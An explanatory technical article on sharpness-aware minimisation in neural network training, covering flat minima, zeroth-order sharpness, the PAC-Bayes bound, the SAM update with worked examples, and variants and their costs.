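# Sharpness-aware minimisation and zeroth-order sharpness in neural network training

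## What is a flat minimum, and why look for one?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training looks for weights that give the network a low loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. SAM looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low when the weights move a short distance in the direction that raises it most. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). It rests on an older idea that networks in a "flat" region do better on new data than networks in a "sharp" one. Zeroth-order sharpness, the main quantity in what follows, is the rise in loss from the current weights to the nearby weights where the loss is highest.

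### Training and its many solutions

A neural network computes an output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights w. For each training example a loss function gives a number ℓᵢ(w), which is small when the network's answer is close to the right one. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w)

The population loss, which is the expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, matters most when a network is in use. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers measure the error on examples kept out of training. A network that does well on those examples generalises well.

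The gradient of L is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and takes a short step the opposite way:

w ← w − η × (average gradient of ℓᵢ over the batch)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. The estimate differs from batch to batch, so the path through weight space is noisy, especially when the batches are small. Most practical optimisers are variants of this rule. Adam, for example, adjusts the step for each weight separately.

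Large networks usually have more weights than training examples, in which case many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly. But for the new input (1, 0), the weights (2, 0) predict 2, while the weights (0, 2) predict 0. All these pairs are global minimisers of the training loss, so we can't use that loss to choose between them.

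Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are random. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With the correct labels and no extra measures against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, which is no better than guessing. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on one set of random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they made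 confident predictions that contradicted one another. With true labels, the disagreement stayed low.

Random labels leave nothing to learn, so these experiments do not settle whether the solutions differ when the labels are right. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found that they do. They first trained a network on damaged copies of the CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then used the resulting weights as the starting point for plain SGD on the real images and labels. A standard network, ResNet18, reached 100% training accuracy this way and only 56.0% test accuracy. From an ordinary random start it also reached 100% on the training images, but 84.8% on the test images. (Strictly, the usual classification loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, so a "global minimiser" in such experiments is a network with a loss close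 to zero that classifies every training image correctly.)

The bad start was artificial, and common training techniques undid most of its harm. When Liu and colleagues added randomly altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the network reached 94.2% test accuracy from the bad start and 94.7% from the random one. The minimiser a network reaches therefore depends on how it is trained. The remaining question is which property of the weights, measurable on the training data alone, a better training method should aim for.

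### Narrow valleys and wide ones

The training loss of a network with a single weight can be drawn as a curve. Suppose the curve has two valleys that both reach down to zero, one narrow and one wide. The bottom of the narrow valley is a sharp minimum, where the loss climbs quickly as the weight moves away. The bottom of the wide valley is a flat minimum, where the loss changes slowly over a larger neighbourhood.

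The test loss is computed on different examples, so its curve differs a little from the training curve. If it is the same curve shifted sideways by a small distance s, a network at the bottom of a training valley sits slightly up the side of the matching test valley. Near the bottom, a valley of curvature h has roughly the shape ½hs², so the shift raises the loss by about that amount. With s = 0.2 and a training loss of zero in both valleys, the test loss is about 0.2 in a narrow valley of curvature 10 and 0.02 in a wide valley of curvature 1.

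This picture is only an intuition. The test loss may not be a shifted copy of the training loss, and the size of the shift may vary between directions and between minima. In the two-weight model above, the curvature is the same at every pair of weights that fits, although the predictions differ. Zhang and colleagues made this point about linear models in general. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) constructs a smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) problem in which a perfectly flat minimiser has a high population loss while a sharp one generalises as well as possible. So flatness is not sufficient for good generalisation in every problem. Whether it helps in the networks people train has to be tested by experiment.

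### Curvature in more than one direction

With one weight, a single number describes how sharp a minimum is. With two or more, the loss can be steep in one direction and gentle in another. Take

L(x, y) = ½(10x² + y²),

which has its minimum at (0, 0). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For this function it has 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that the curvature is 10 along x and 1 along y. A move of length 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.05 along x, and by 0.005 along y.

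The top eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, is the curvature in the most curved direction, here 10, and it determines how much the worst small move of a given length raises the loss. The trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions, here 11. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature in a random direction, here 5.5, so a random move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0275 on average.

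λmax and the average curvature are not far apart in two dimensions, but they can be in a network. If one direction out of a million has curvature 10 and all the others have none, λmax is still 10, but the average curvature is 0.00001. The same minimum is fairly sharp by λmax and almost perfectly flat by the average, so "flat" is ambiguous unless one says which measure is being used.

The full Hessian is also far too big to work with. It would have about 2.7 trillion entries for the network of 1.65 million weights that Zhang and colleagues trained. Researchers studying flatness therefore use substitutes that need less computation, most of which involve moving the weights slightly and measuring how the loss changes.

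### The idea before SAM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described flat minima, and an algorithm for finding them, in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. Their longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error remains approximately constant. They argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because each weight can be stated with only a few digits, whereas at a sharp minimum a small rounding error spoils the network. The minimum description length principle, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations, then suggests that the network at the flat minimum will generalise better.

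The algorithm searches for the largest box around the current weights within which the training error stays below a tolerable level. The box's half-width along each weight's axis is the precision to which that weight must be specified. Training minimises the training error plus a penalty proportional to the number of bits needed to specify the weights, given by the sum of −log(half-width) over all the weights.

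One of their tests was a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no method can achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Ten conventionally trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks trained with the new method from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it. These networks were tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

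Bigger batches let engineers spread the work of each training step over more processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest training loss in a small box around the final weights, where a weight of size 1 could move by at most 0.002. They recorded the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights.

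| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
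| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In all six cases the large-batch network was sharper and had the lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues argued that the noisy steps of small-batch training push the weights out of narrow valleys, while the smoother steps of large-batch training let them settle there. They also found that the loss around the sharp solutions was steep in only about 5% of directions and fairly flat in the rest.

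The link is only a loose correlation, though. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than a hundredfold and accuracy fell by 0.22 points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose about ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.13 points. The batch size could also have affected test accuracy in another way. A larger batch means fewer weight updates per pass through the data, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to the number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number.

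In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied much more than batch size. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared 40 measures that might predict the gap between training and test error. The main set of 2,187 networks combined three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay (shrinking weights towards zero). They stopped training every network at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have helped predict the gap.

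Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by rank correlation. A score of 1 means the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means it ranks every pair incorrectly. A sharpness measure based on the worst-case change to the weights scored 0.400. A version that scales the change to the size of each weight scored 0.484, meaning it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. A well-known theoretical bound based on the spectral norms of the layers scored −0.537, so networks it rated as more complex tended to generalise better.

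Sharpness measures did best overall, but when only dropout varied, the unscaled measure tended to rank the networks in reverse, with a score of −0.359. The study covered fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets, without the altered training images that practitioners normally add. The researchers took care to separate cause from coincidence, but called their method only a small step towards that goal.

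If flat minima do tend to generalise better, it makes sense to search for them directly. Keskar and colleagues had already formulated this as minimising the highest loss within a fixed distance of the weights, but they set the idea aside because finding that highest loss at every step would take far too much computation. Other methods were less direct. Entropy-SGD (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016) steers training towards wide valleys, and weight averaging (Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) takes the mean of the weights at several points along the training path. Foret and colleagues cited both methods when they wrote that a practical algorithm which seeks flat minima and improves a range of leading models had so far been "elusive". Two of Foret's co-authors, Behnam Neyshabur and Hossein Mobahi, had also worked on the comparison of 40 measures.

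Foret and colleagues replaced the slow inner search with a fast approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, describe two other proposals that are nearly identical. Wu and colleagues published theirs in 2020 for adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs deliberately altered to fool it. Zheng and colleagues developed theirs concurrently, in a paper dated 2021, and like Foret and colleagues aimed to improve ordinary test accuracy. All three methods move the weights in a harmful direction at every training step before computing the update. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call the whole family SAM and concentrate on the version by Foret and colleagues, which takes a single uphill step to find the bad point.

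## What does SAM minimise, and what is zeroth-order sharpness?

Ordinary training minimises L(w), the training loss at a single setting of the weights. SAM minimises the highest training loss in a small ball around that setting. Foret and colleagues wrote the problem as

min over w of { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) } + λ‖w‖²

Here ε is a list of changes, one for each weight, and its norm ‖ε‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius ρ is the largest norm that ε may have. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, and λ, which is unrelated to the eigenvalue λmax, sets its strength.

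This is a min-max problem. For each candidate w, the inner problem is to find the change ε that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find the w with the lowest worst-case loss. The perturbed weights w + ε are used only to evaluate w, and the trained network uses w itself.

The radius is the one new setting a user has to choose. Foret and colleagues searched over values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found 0.05 to be a solid default. A change of length 0.05, spread evenly over a network of 1.65 million weights, moves each weight by only about 0.00004, but the ball also contains changes that fall on just a few weights. Foret and colleagues also allowed for other ways of measuring length, but ordinary Euclidean length typically worked best.

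### Splitting the objective

Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the SAM objective into two parts:

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) = L(w) + R0(w)

R0(w) = { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) } − L(w)

R0 is the zeroth-order sharpness. It can't be negative, because ε = 0 is one of the permitted changes.

The name comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*. A function's value counts as its zeroth derivative and its slope as its first. R0 is zeroth-order because it is defined as a difference between two loss values, without using slope or curvature. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wanted to contrast it with a first-order measure built from gradient norms, which a later section covers. They wrote "zeroth-order flatness", but "sharpness" is clearer because a larger R0 means a less flat region.

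Other papers use different names for R0. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) call it "worst-direction sharpness" in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, and Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022) call it the "surrogate gap" in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*. The term "zeroth-order sharpness" is now common in work on continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones, but its meaning varies. *A Faster Path to Continual Learning* (2026) uses it for the difference R0, while *Beyond Sharpness* (2026) uses it for the worst-case loss itself, L + R0.

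### Slope away from a minimum, curvature at one

R0 depends on both the slope and the curvature of the loss, even though its definition contains only loss values. We again use L(x, y) = ½(10x² + y²) as an example, with ρ = 0.1.

At the minimum (0, 0) the slope is zero and the worst move goes along x, so R0 is the 0.05 found earlier, or ½ × 10 × 0.1². In general, at a minimum and for small ρ,

R0 ≈ ½ · λmax · ρ²

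Zhuang and colleagues write the same relation as λmax ≈ 2R0/ρ². So at a local minimum, for a fixed ρ, either R0 or the top eigenvalue can be estimated from the other.

At (1, 0) the loss is 5 and the gradient is (10, 0). The worst move goes straight uphill to (1.1, 0), where the loss is 6.05, so R0 is 1.05. Slope accounts for 1.0 of this increase (ρ times the gradient norm), and curvature accounts for the remaining 0.05. The table shows two more points.

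| Point | Loss L | ρ × gradient norm | R0 | SAM objective L + R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.1125 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 6.05 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.605 |

Along the x axis, slope and curvature contribute equally to R0 at a distance of 0.05 from the minimum, which is half the radius. Further out, the slope contributes more. At (0, 1), the worst move goes along y, the direction of the slope, and R0 is 0.105. The large curvature along x doesn't affect this value, although it would determine R0 at the minimum.

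So a high R0 in the middle of training may only mean that the weights are still on a slope, and it is not evidence of a sharp minimum. We can use R0 to compare the curvature of two networks only when both are close to a minimum and ρ is the same, because the slope part of R0 grows in proportion to ρ and the curvature part in proportion to ρ².

### What the sum hides

SAM minimises L + R0, so a sharp minimum with low loss can have the same objective as a flat minimum with higher loss. For example, with ρ = 0.1, a minimum with zero loss and a top eigenvalue of 10 has an R0 of 0.05, while one with a loss of 0.045 and a top eigenvalue of 1 has an R0 of 0.005. The SAM objective is 0.05 at both. If the loss at the flat minimum were 0.06, the sharp minimum would have the lower objective.

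Zhuang and colleagues made this point with a drawing of three valleys and a short lemma showing that, of two local minima, the one with the lower SAM objective need not have the lower top eigenvalue. They concluded that SAM does not always favour flat minima, and proposed a method that also reduces R0 separately.

This is correct as a statement about the objective, but it is not obviously a defect. R0 alone would be a poor target, since a network that gives the same useless answer to every input can sit on a wide plateau where R0 is close to zero. Zhuang and colleagues agree that a flat solution with a high loss is worthless, and their method is designed to lower R0 while leaving the SAM objective unchanged. It remains unclear how much extra loss is acceptable for a given gain in flatness. The SAM objective weights loss and R0 equally, and only ρ can change the balance. With ρ = 0.2 instead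 of 0.1, the objective in the example is 0.2 at the sharp minimum and 0.065 at the flat one, so the flat minimum is now clearly better by this measure.

The ambiguity also matters less when the network can fit its training data almost perfectly than when the training loss stays well above zero. If many settings of the weights have a loss near zero, L hardly differs between them, so the SAM objective ranks them by R0. The search for flat minima began under these conditions.

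### The bound that motivated SAM

Foret and colleagues did not rest the objective on the intuition about valleys alone. They also proved an upper limit on the population loss that contains the highest nearby training loss. It is a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the bound holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples, and it is Bayesian in that it compares a distribution over weights fixed before training with one chosen afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

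population loss(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + √( [ k · log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²) · (1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + c ] / (n − 1) )

The first term on the right is the SAM objective without its weight penalty. The square-root term accounts for the training set being only a sample. Here n is the number of training examples, k is the number of weights, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and c stands for smaller terms that grow only logarithmically. The square-root term shrinks with more examples and grows with more or larger weights. Increasing ρ reduces this term but increases the first.

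The theorem's one condition is that adding Gaussian noise to the weights must not lower the population loss. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for the final weights of a trained network, but not for every choice of weights.

The practical objective uses λ‖w‖² in place of the whole square root, because the square root's exact form depends heavily on the details of the proof. The bound therefore inspired the objective but does not imply it.

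The proof starts from a general theorem about networks with random weights. Choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and another, Q, afterwards. The average population loss of networks drawn from Q is at most their average training loss plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P. Foret and colleagues took Q to be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around the trained weights, and P to be wider Gaussian noise around zero. The divergence is then at most

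½ [ 1 + k · log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) ]

and this is how the number of weights gets into the result. Up to this point the bound contains the average training loss under random noise, and no maximum.

The proof introduces the maximum at the end. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise is nearly always close to σ√k, so if ρ is slightly larger than that, almost all the noise falls inside the ball of radius ρ. The average loss over the noise inside the ball is at most the maximum loss in the ball, so the proof can replace the average with the maximum.

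That last step is valid, but it can only loosen the bound, sometimes greatly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the extension to the worst case as "post hoc". The proof needs only the average rise in loss over random moves, while SAM minimises the rise from the worst move. At the minimum described earlier, with one curved direction in a million, the worst move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05, and a random move of the same length raises it by 0.00000005 on average.

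Wen and colleagues conclude that the theory supports minimising average sharpness. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), the doctoral thesis of Foret's co-author Behnam Neyshabur, had already recommended expected sharpness over the worst case when working with PAC-Bayes bounds. Although the proof best supports average sharpness, random perturbations improve test accuracy only marginally in the experiments covered in a later section, and worst-case perturbations work better.

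The bound is also far too large to be informative for networks of ordinary size. The proof is for a loss that can't exceed 1, such as an error rate, so a limit above 1 gives no information. By the calculation of Foret and colleagues, this happens whenever

‖w‖² > ρ² · (exp(4n/k) − 1)

For 50,000 training images, 1.65 million weights and ρ = 0.05, the threshold is a weight norm of about 0.018. Real networks have much larger weight norms. If the norm were 10, the square root alone would be about 18.7, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

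Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this bound, besides being loose, ranks training methods incorrectly. The practical version of SAM takes its maximum separately over small groups of examples, which gives an even higher worst-case loss. A bound extended to that version would therefore predict the worst generalisation for the variant that generalises best.

More recent theory has not closed the gap. The bound in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) replaces the highest nearby loss with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but it still grows with the number of weights. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, removed that dependence by analysing how much the trained weights would change if one example were missing from the training set. They proved that, for wide networks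 with a single hidden layer and data that such networks can fit easily, the expected difference between population and training loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

However, their theorem covers only tiny perturbations. The radius ρ must be at most 1/(ηT²), where η is the step size and T the number of steps. For a step size of 0.1 and 50,000 steps, that limit is 0.000000004, more than ten million times smaller than the usual 0.05. The theorem also allows ρ = 0, which is plain gradient descent, and in the proof a positive ρ only adds to the error. The theorem therefore shows that SAM can generalise well in this setting, but gives no reason to expect it to do better than ordinary training. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain SAM's advantage.

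The case for SAM therefore rests on experiments. The bound gives little more than a reason to think that low loss throughout a neighbourhood might help.

### A different use of "zeroth-order"

"Zeroth-order optimisation" is an older and unrelated term for training without gradients. It is useful when gradients are unavailable or take too much memory to compute. A common method draws a random direction u, measures the loss a short way along it and the same distance the other way, and uses

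[ L(w + su) − L(w − su) ] / (2s) × u

as a stand-in for the gradient, where s is a small number. At (1, 0) in the example above, with u pointing along x and s = 0.1, the two losses are 6.05 and 4.05. The estimate is 2.0/0.2 = 10, which is the true slope. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, earlier researchers used such methods to fine-tune a language model with 30 billion weights on one graphics processor, where gradient-based training needed eight.

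"Zeroth-order" refers to the quantity being minimised in "zeroth-order sharpness", but to the information available to the optimiser in "zeroth-order optimisation". Standard SAM minimises a zeroth-order quantity, but it is a first-order method because it computes gradients at every step.

Gradient-free training is also related to sharpness, which makes the shared term "zeroth-order" more confusing. The estimate above, averaged over random directions, is the gradient of a smoothed loss, roughly L(w) + (s²/2) × the trace of the Hessian. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that, for smooth convex losses, this form of gradient-free training approaches the minimisers with the smallest trace. It therefore favours flatness on average, while R0 measures the worst case.

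Gong and Li (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting*, joined the two with the objective

(1/t) · log( average of exp(t · L(w + ε)) )

where the average runs over random perturbations ε. When t is close to zero this is the average nearby loss, and as t grows it approaches the highest one. If half the perturbations give a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1, the value rises from 0.5 for very small t to 0.93 at t = 10. Their algorithm estimates the gradient of this objective from loss values alone, and on a range of language tasks it generalised better than standard gradient-free training.

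Two similarly named methods also avoid some or all of SAM's gradient computations. *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) approximates SAM's behaviour without computing gradients, and *ZO-SAM* (2026) replaces one of SAM's two gradient computations per step with an estimate from loss values.

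## How is one training step computed, and what does it cost?

Foret and colleagues approximated the maximum in the SAM objective with a formula, so that a training step needs only two gradient computations.

### From the objective to an update

Over a short distance the loss is close to a straight slope:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + g · ε

Here g is the gradient at w. The dot product g · ε multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of ε and adds up the results. It equals ‖g‖ times ‖ε‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when ε points the same way as g and has the full length ρ:

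ε̂ = ρ · g / ‖g‖

This approximate worst perturbation goes straight uphill for a distance ρ. The predicted rise in loss is ρ‖g‖, the slope part of R0.

The next task is to lower L(w + ε̂) by changing w. A change in w moves the centre of the ball, and it also alters the direction of ε̂. The chain rule gives one term for each effect. Writing g′ for the gradient at w + ε̂ and H for the Hessian at w,

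gradient of L(w + ε̂) = g′ + (ρ/‖g‖) · H · (g′ − the part of g′ parallel to g)

A program can compute the second term without writing out the whole Hessian, but this takes extra time. Foret and colleagues dropped the term and kept g′. They compared the two versions on a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction in the first half of training and differed more towards the end. The network trained without the Hessian term had the lower test error, which Foret and colleagues could not explain.

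With SGD as the base optimiser, the algorithm is:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the batch's average loss at w.
3. Set ε̂ = ρ · g/‖g‖ and move the weights to w + ε̂.
4. Compute g′, the gradient of the same batch's loss at w + ε̂.
5. Go back to w and update it: w ← w − η · g′.
6. Repeat from line 1 until training ends.

Both gradients come from the same batch, so ε̂ is chosen to raise the loss on those examples and may not raise it on the whole training set. A later section explains why this matters.

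Line 5 can use any gradient-based optimiser. The pseudocode in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows either SGD or Adam. The optimiser receives only g′, and g is used only to find ε̂. Adam rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which can hide part of SAM's effect. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so SAM changes a weight's step only if it flips the gradient's sign. Other differences appear once the averages include gradients from several steps.

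### One step by hand

Take L = ½(10x² + y²) again, starting from (0.1, 1) with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05.

| | Along x (curvature 10) | Along y (curvature 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient g | 1 | 1 |
| Perturbation ε̂ | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Perturbed point | 0.171 | 1.071 |
| Perturbed gradient g′ | 1.707 | 1.071 |
| After an SGD step | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After a SAM step | 0.015 | 0.946 |

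The gradient is the same in both directions, so SGD moves equally far along each. SAM moves 71% further than SGD along x, the sharp direction, but only 7% further along y. The reason is that the slope changes faster where the curvature is higher. For a quadratic loss like this one, SAM multiplies the gradient in a direction of curvature h by

1 + ρh/‖g‖

which here is 1.707 along x and 1.071 along y. For other losses, the corresponding approximation is g′ ≈ g + ρHg/‖g‖. As Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, this is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖. To this approximation, then, a SAM step lowers the loss and the steepness of the loss together.

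Both shortcuts in the derivation have a small effect here. Including the Hessian term would change the update from (1.707, 1.071) to (1.932, 1.048), which is nearly the same direction. The perturbation ε̂ raises the loss by 0.169, while the true worst point in the ball, which lies further along x, raises it by 0.175. The next section discusses whether a more exact maximisation helps in practice.

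### Why SAM normalises the gradient

Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every perturbation the length ρ, however steep the slope. Several theoretical papers omit the division to simplify the algebra, and use ε = ρg. *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Dai, Ahn and Sra, 2023) showed that this omission changes how the algorithm behaves.

The two versions also differ in stability. On a quadratic loss with top curvature β, gradient descent converges if the learning rate is below 2/β. Dai and colleagues proved that under this condition SAM stays near the minimum for any ρ, whereas the unnormalised version can diverge once the learning rate exceeds 2/(β + ρβ²). In the example above, β is 10, so the limit is 0.2 for gradient descent but only 0.033 for the unnormalised version with ρ = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.05, the unnormalised version doubles its distance from the minimum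 along x at every step, while normalised SAM, started on the x axis, ends up alternating between about x = 0.17 and x = −0.17.

SAM's perturbation never shrinks, so the weights keep bouncing around a minimum instead of settling exactly at it, and the remaining loss grows with ηρ². But the fixed length can also help when the minima form a connected valley floor, as they do in large networks. Near the floor, the gradient g is almost zero, so an unnormalised perturbation almost vanishes and the weights stop moving. A fixed-length perturbation still reaches up the valley wall, where the gradient can have a component along the floor.

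Dai and colleagues analysed this with a loss that depends only on the product xy and is lowest when xy = 0, so every point on the two axes is a minimum. The curvature at (0, y) is proportional to y², so the flattest minimum is at the origin. According to their formulas, with a learning rate of 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, gradient descent stops near y² = 5 and unnormalised SAM stops near y² = 3.7. SAM drifts along the axis until it is close to the origin.

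The same pattern appeared in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training started from a bad global minimiser, of the type that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas constructed, with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. Gradient descent stayed at 48%, while SAM raised the test accuracy and kept the training accuracy at 100%. Unnormalised SAM stayed put when ρ was small and left the set of minimisers when ρ was larger. SAM also improved on a more natural starting point, a minimiser found by full-batch gradient descent, where unnormalised SAM again got stuck.

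Normalisation may matter less in ordinary training from a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM performed similarly with and without it on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. There is better evidence that normalised SAM works well across a wider range of ρ.

### Choosing ρ

Foret and colleagues chose the learning rate and the weight penalty for ordinary training before searching for ρ. The best value varied with the network and the data. It was 0.01 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 0.05 for most networks on CIFAR-10, and 0.2 for a PyramidNet (a very deep convolutional network) on CIFAR-100. For the PyramidNet, the default of 0.05 gave most of the improvement, reducing test error from 19.7% with SGD to 15.4%, while the tuned value reduced it to 14.6%.

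Setting ρ to 0.05 worked much less well than 0.1 when many training labels were wrong. In one experiment, Foret and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, trained a network with SAM, and then trained a second network on the labels that the first predicted. The error on correctly labelled validation images was 31.2% without SAM, 25.6% with ρ = 0.05, 6.0% with 0.1, 7.4% with 0.2 and 40.9% with 0.5.

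Values of ρ do not carry over between variants of the algorithm. Liu, Mai and colleagues got their best results with ρ = 1.0 in a version that scales the perturbation separately for each layer, and one of the 2026 methods below uses 2.0. These versions perturb the weights in different directions or measure the perturbation's length differently, so a larger ρ does not necessarily mean a more severe perturbation.

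### Fixing the loss increase instead of the radius

With a fixed radius, the predicted rise in loss, ρ‖g‖, changes with the slope. Wang and colleagues proposed fixing the predicted rise at a chosen budget σ and letting the radius vary:

ρₜ = σ / ‖g‖

If σ is 0.141, the radius is the familiar 0.1 at (0.1, 1) and 1 at (0.01, 0.1), where the gradient is ten times smaller. Because the radius can become very large near a minimum, the algorithm can cap the radius and shrink σ to zero towards the end of training.

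Wang and colleagues argue that slope dominates the SAM objective for most of training, although flatness refers to curvature. In the worked step, slope accounts for 0.141 of the 0.169 rise and curvature for the rest. They reason that with a fixed budget the slope always contributes σ, a constant with zero gradient, so only the curvature part can influence the update.

That explanation is not quite right. The program treats ε̂ as fixed when it computes g′, but the slope term g · ε̂ still depends on w through g, and its gradient is Hε̂. Ordinary SAM contains the same kind of term. To first order, and ignoring the cap, the new update is g + σHg/‖g‖², which is the gradient of L + σ log‖g‖. The method therefore still penalises the gradient norm, but on a logarithmic scale, so halving a small norm reduces the penalty by as much as halving a large one.

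The method, called LE-SAM, still beat SAM on CIFAR-100 by 1.34 to 1.49 percentage points on three networks. A ResNet-18 reached 81.51% test accuracy, compared with 80.17% for SAM and 78.31% for SGD. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the advantage over SAM was 0.71 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.77 for a ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10 it was at most 0.33 points. LE-SAM computes two gradients per step, as SAM does, so it saves no time over SAM. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 9.32 seconds for the ResNet-18, compared with 9.06 for SAM. LE-SAM also has more settings to tune, and Wang and colleagues used different budgets and caps for different networks.

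### The price of a second gradient

SAM computes the gradient twice per step, and this takes up most of the step, so SAM takes nearly twice as long as its base optimiser. The second computation cannot start until the first has produced ε̂, so extra processors can't run the two side by side. To account for the extra computation in their comparisons, Foret and colleagues let the runs without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs.

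Liu, Mai and colleagues measured how SAM affects training time and accuracy on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Training on ImageNet with AdamW, a version of Adam, took 59.7 seconds per epoch and gave 74.7% accuracy. Adding SAM raised the time to 103.1 seconds per epoch and the accuracy to 79.8%.

The simplest way to reduce SAM's computation is to use it on only some of the steps. With SAM on every fifth step, the transformer lost most of the gain, reaching only 75.7%. A WideResNet on CIFAR-100 kept most of its gain, scoring 83.8%, against 84.4% for full SAM and 81.7% for SGD. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, found a similar result when each step used SAM with probability one half. Their transformer scored 69.58%, barely above the 69.16% of AdamW alone, while full SAM reached 71.19%. A method that picks the steps according to the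 local shape of the loss did better, at 72.06%.

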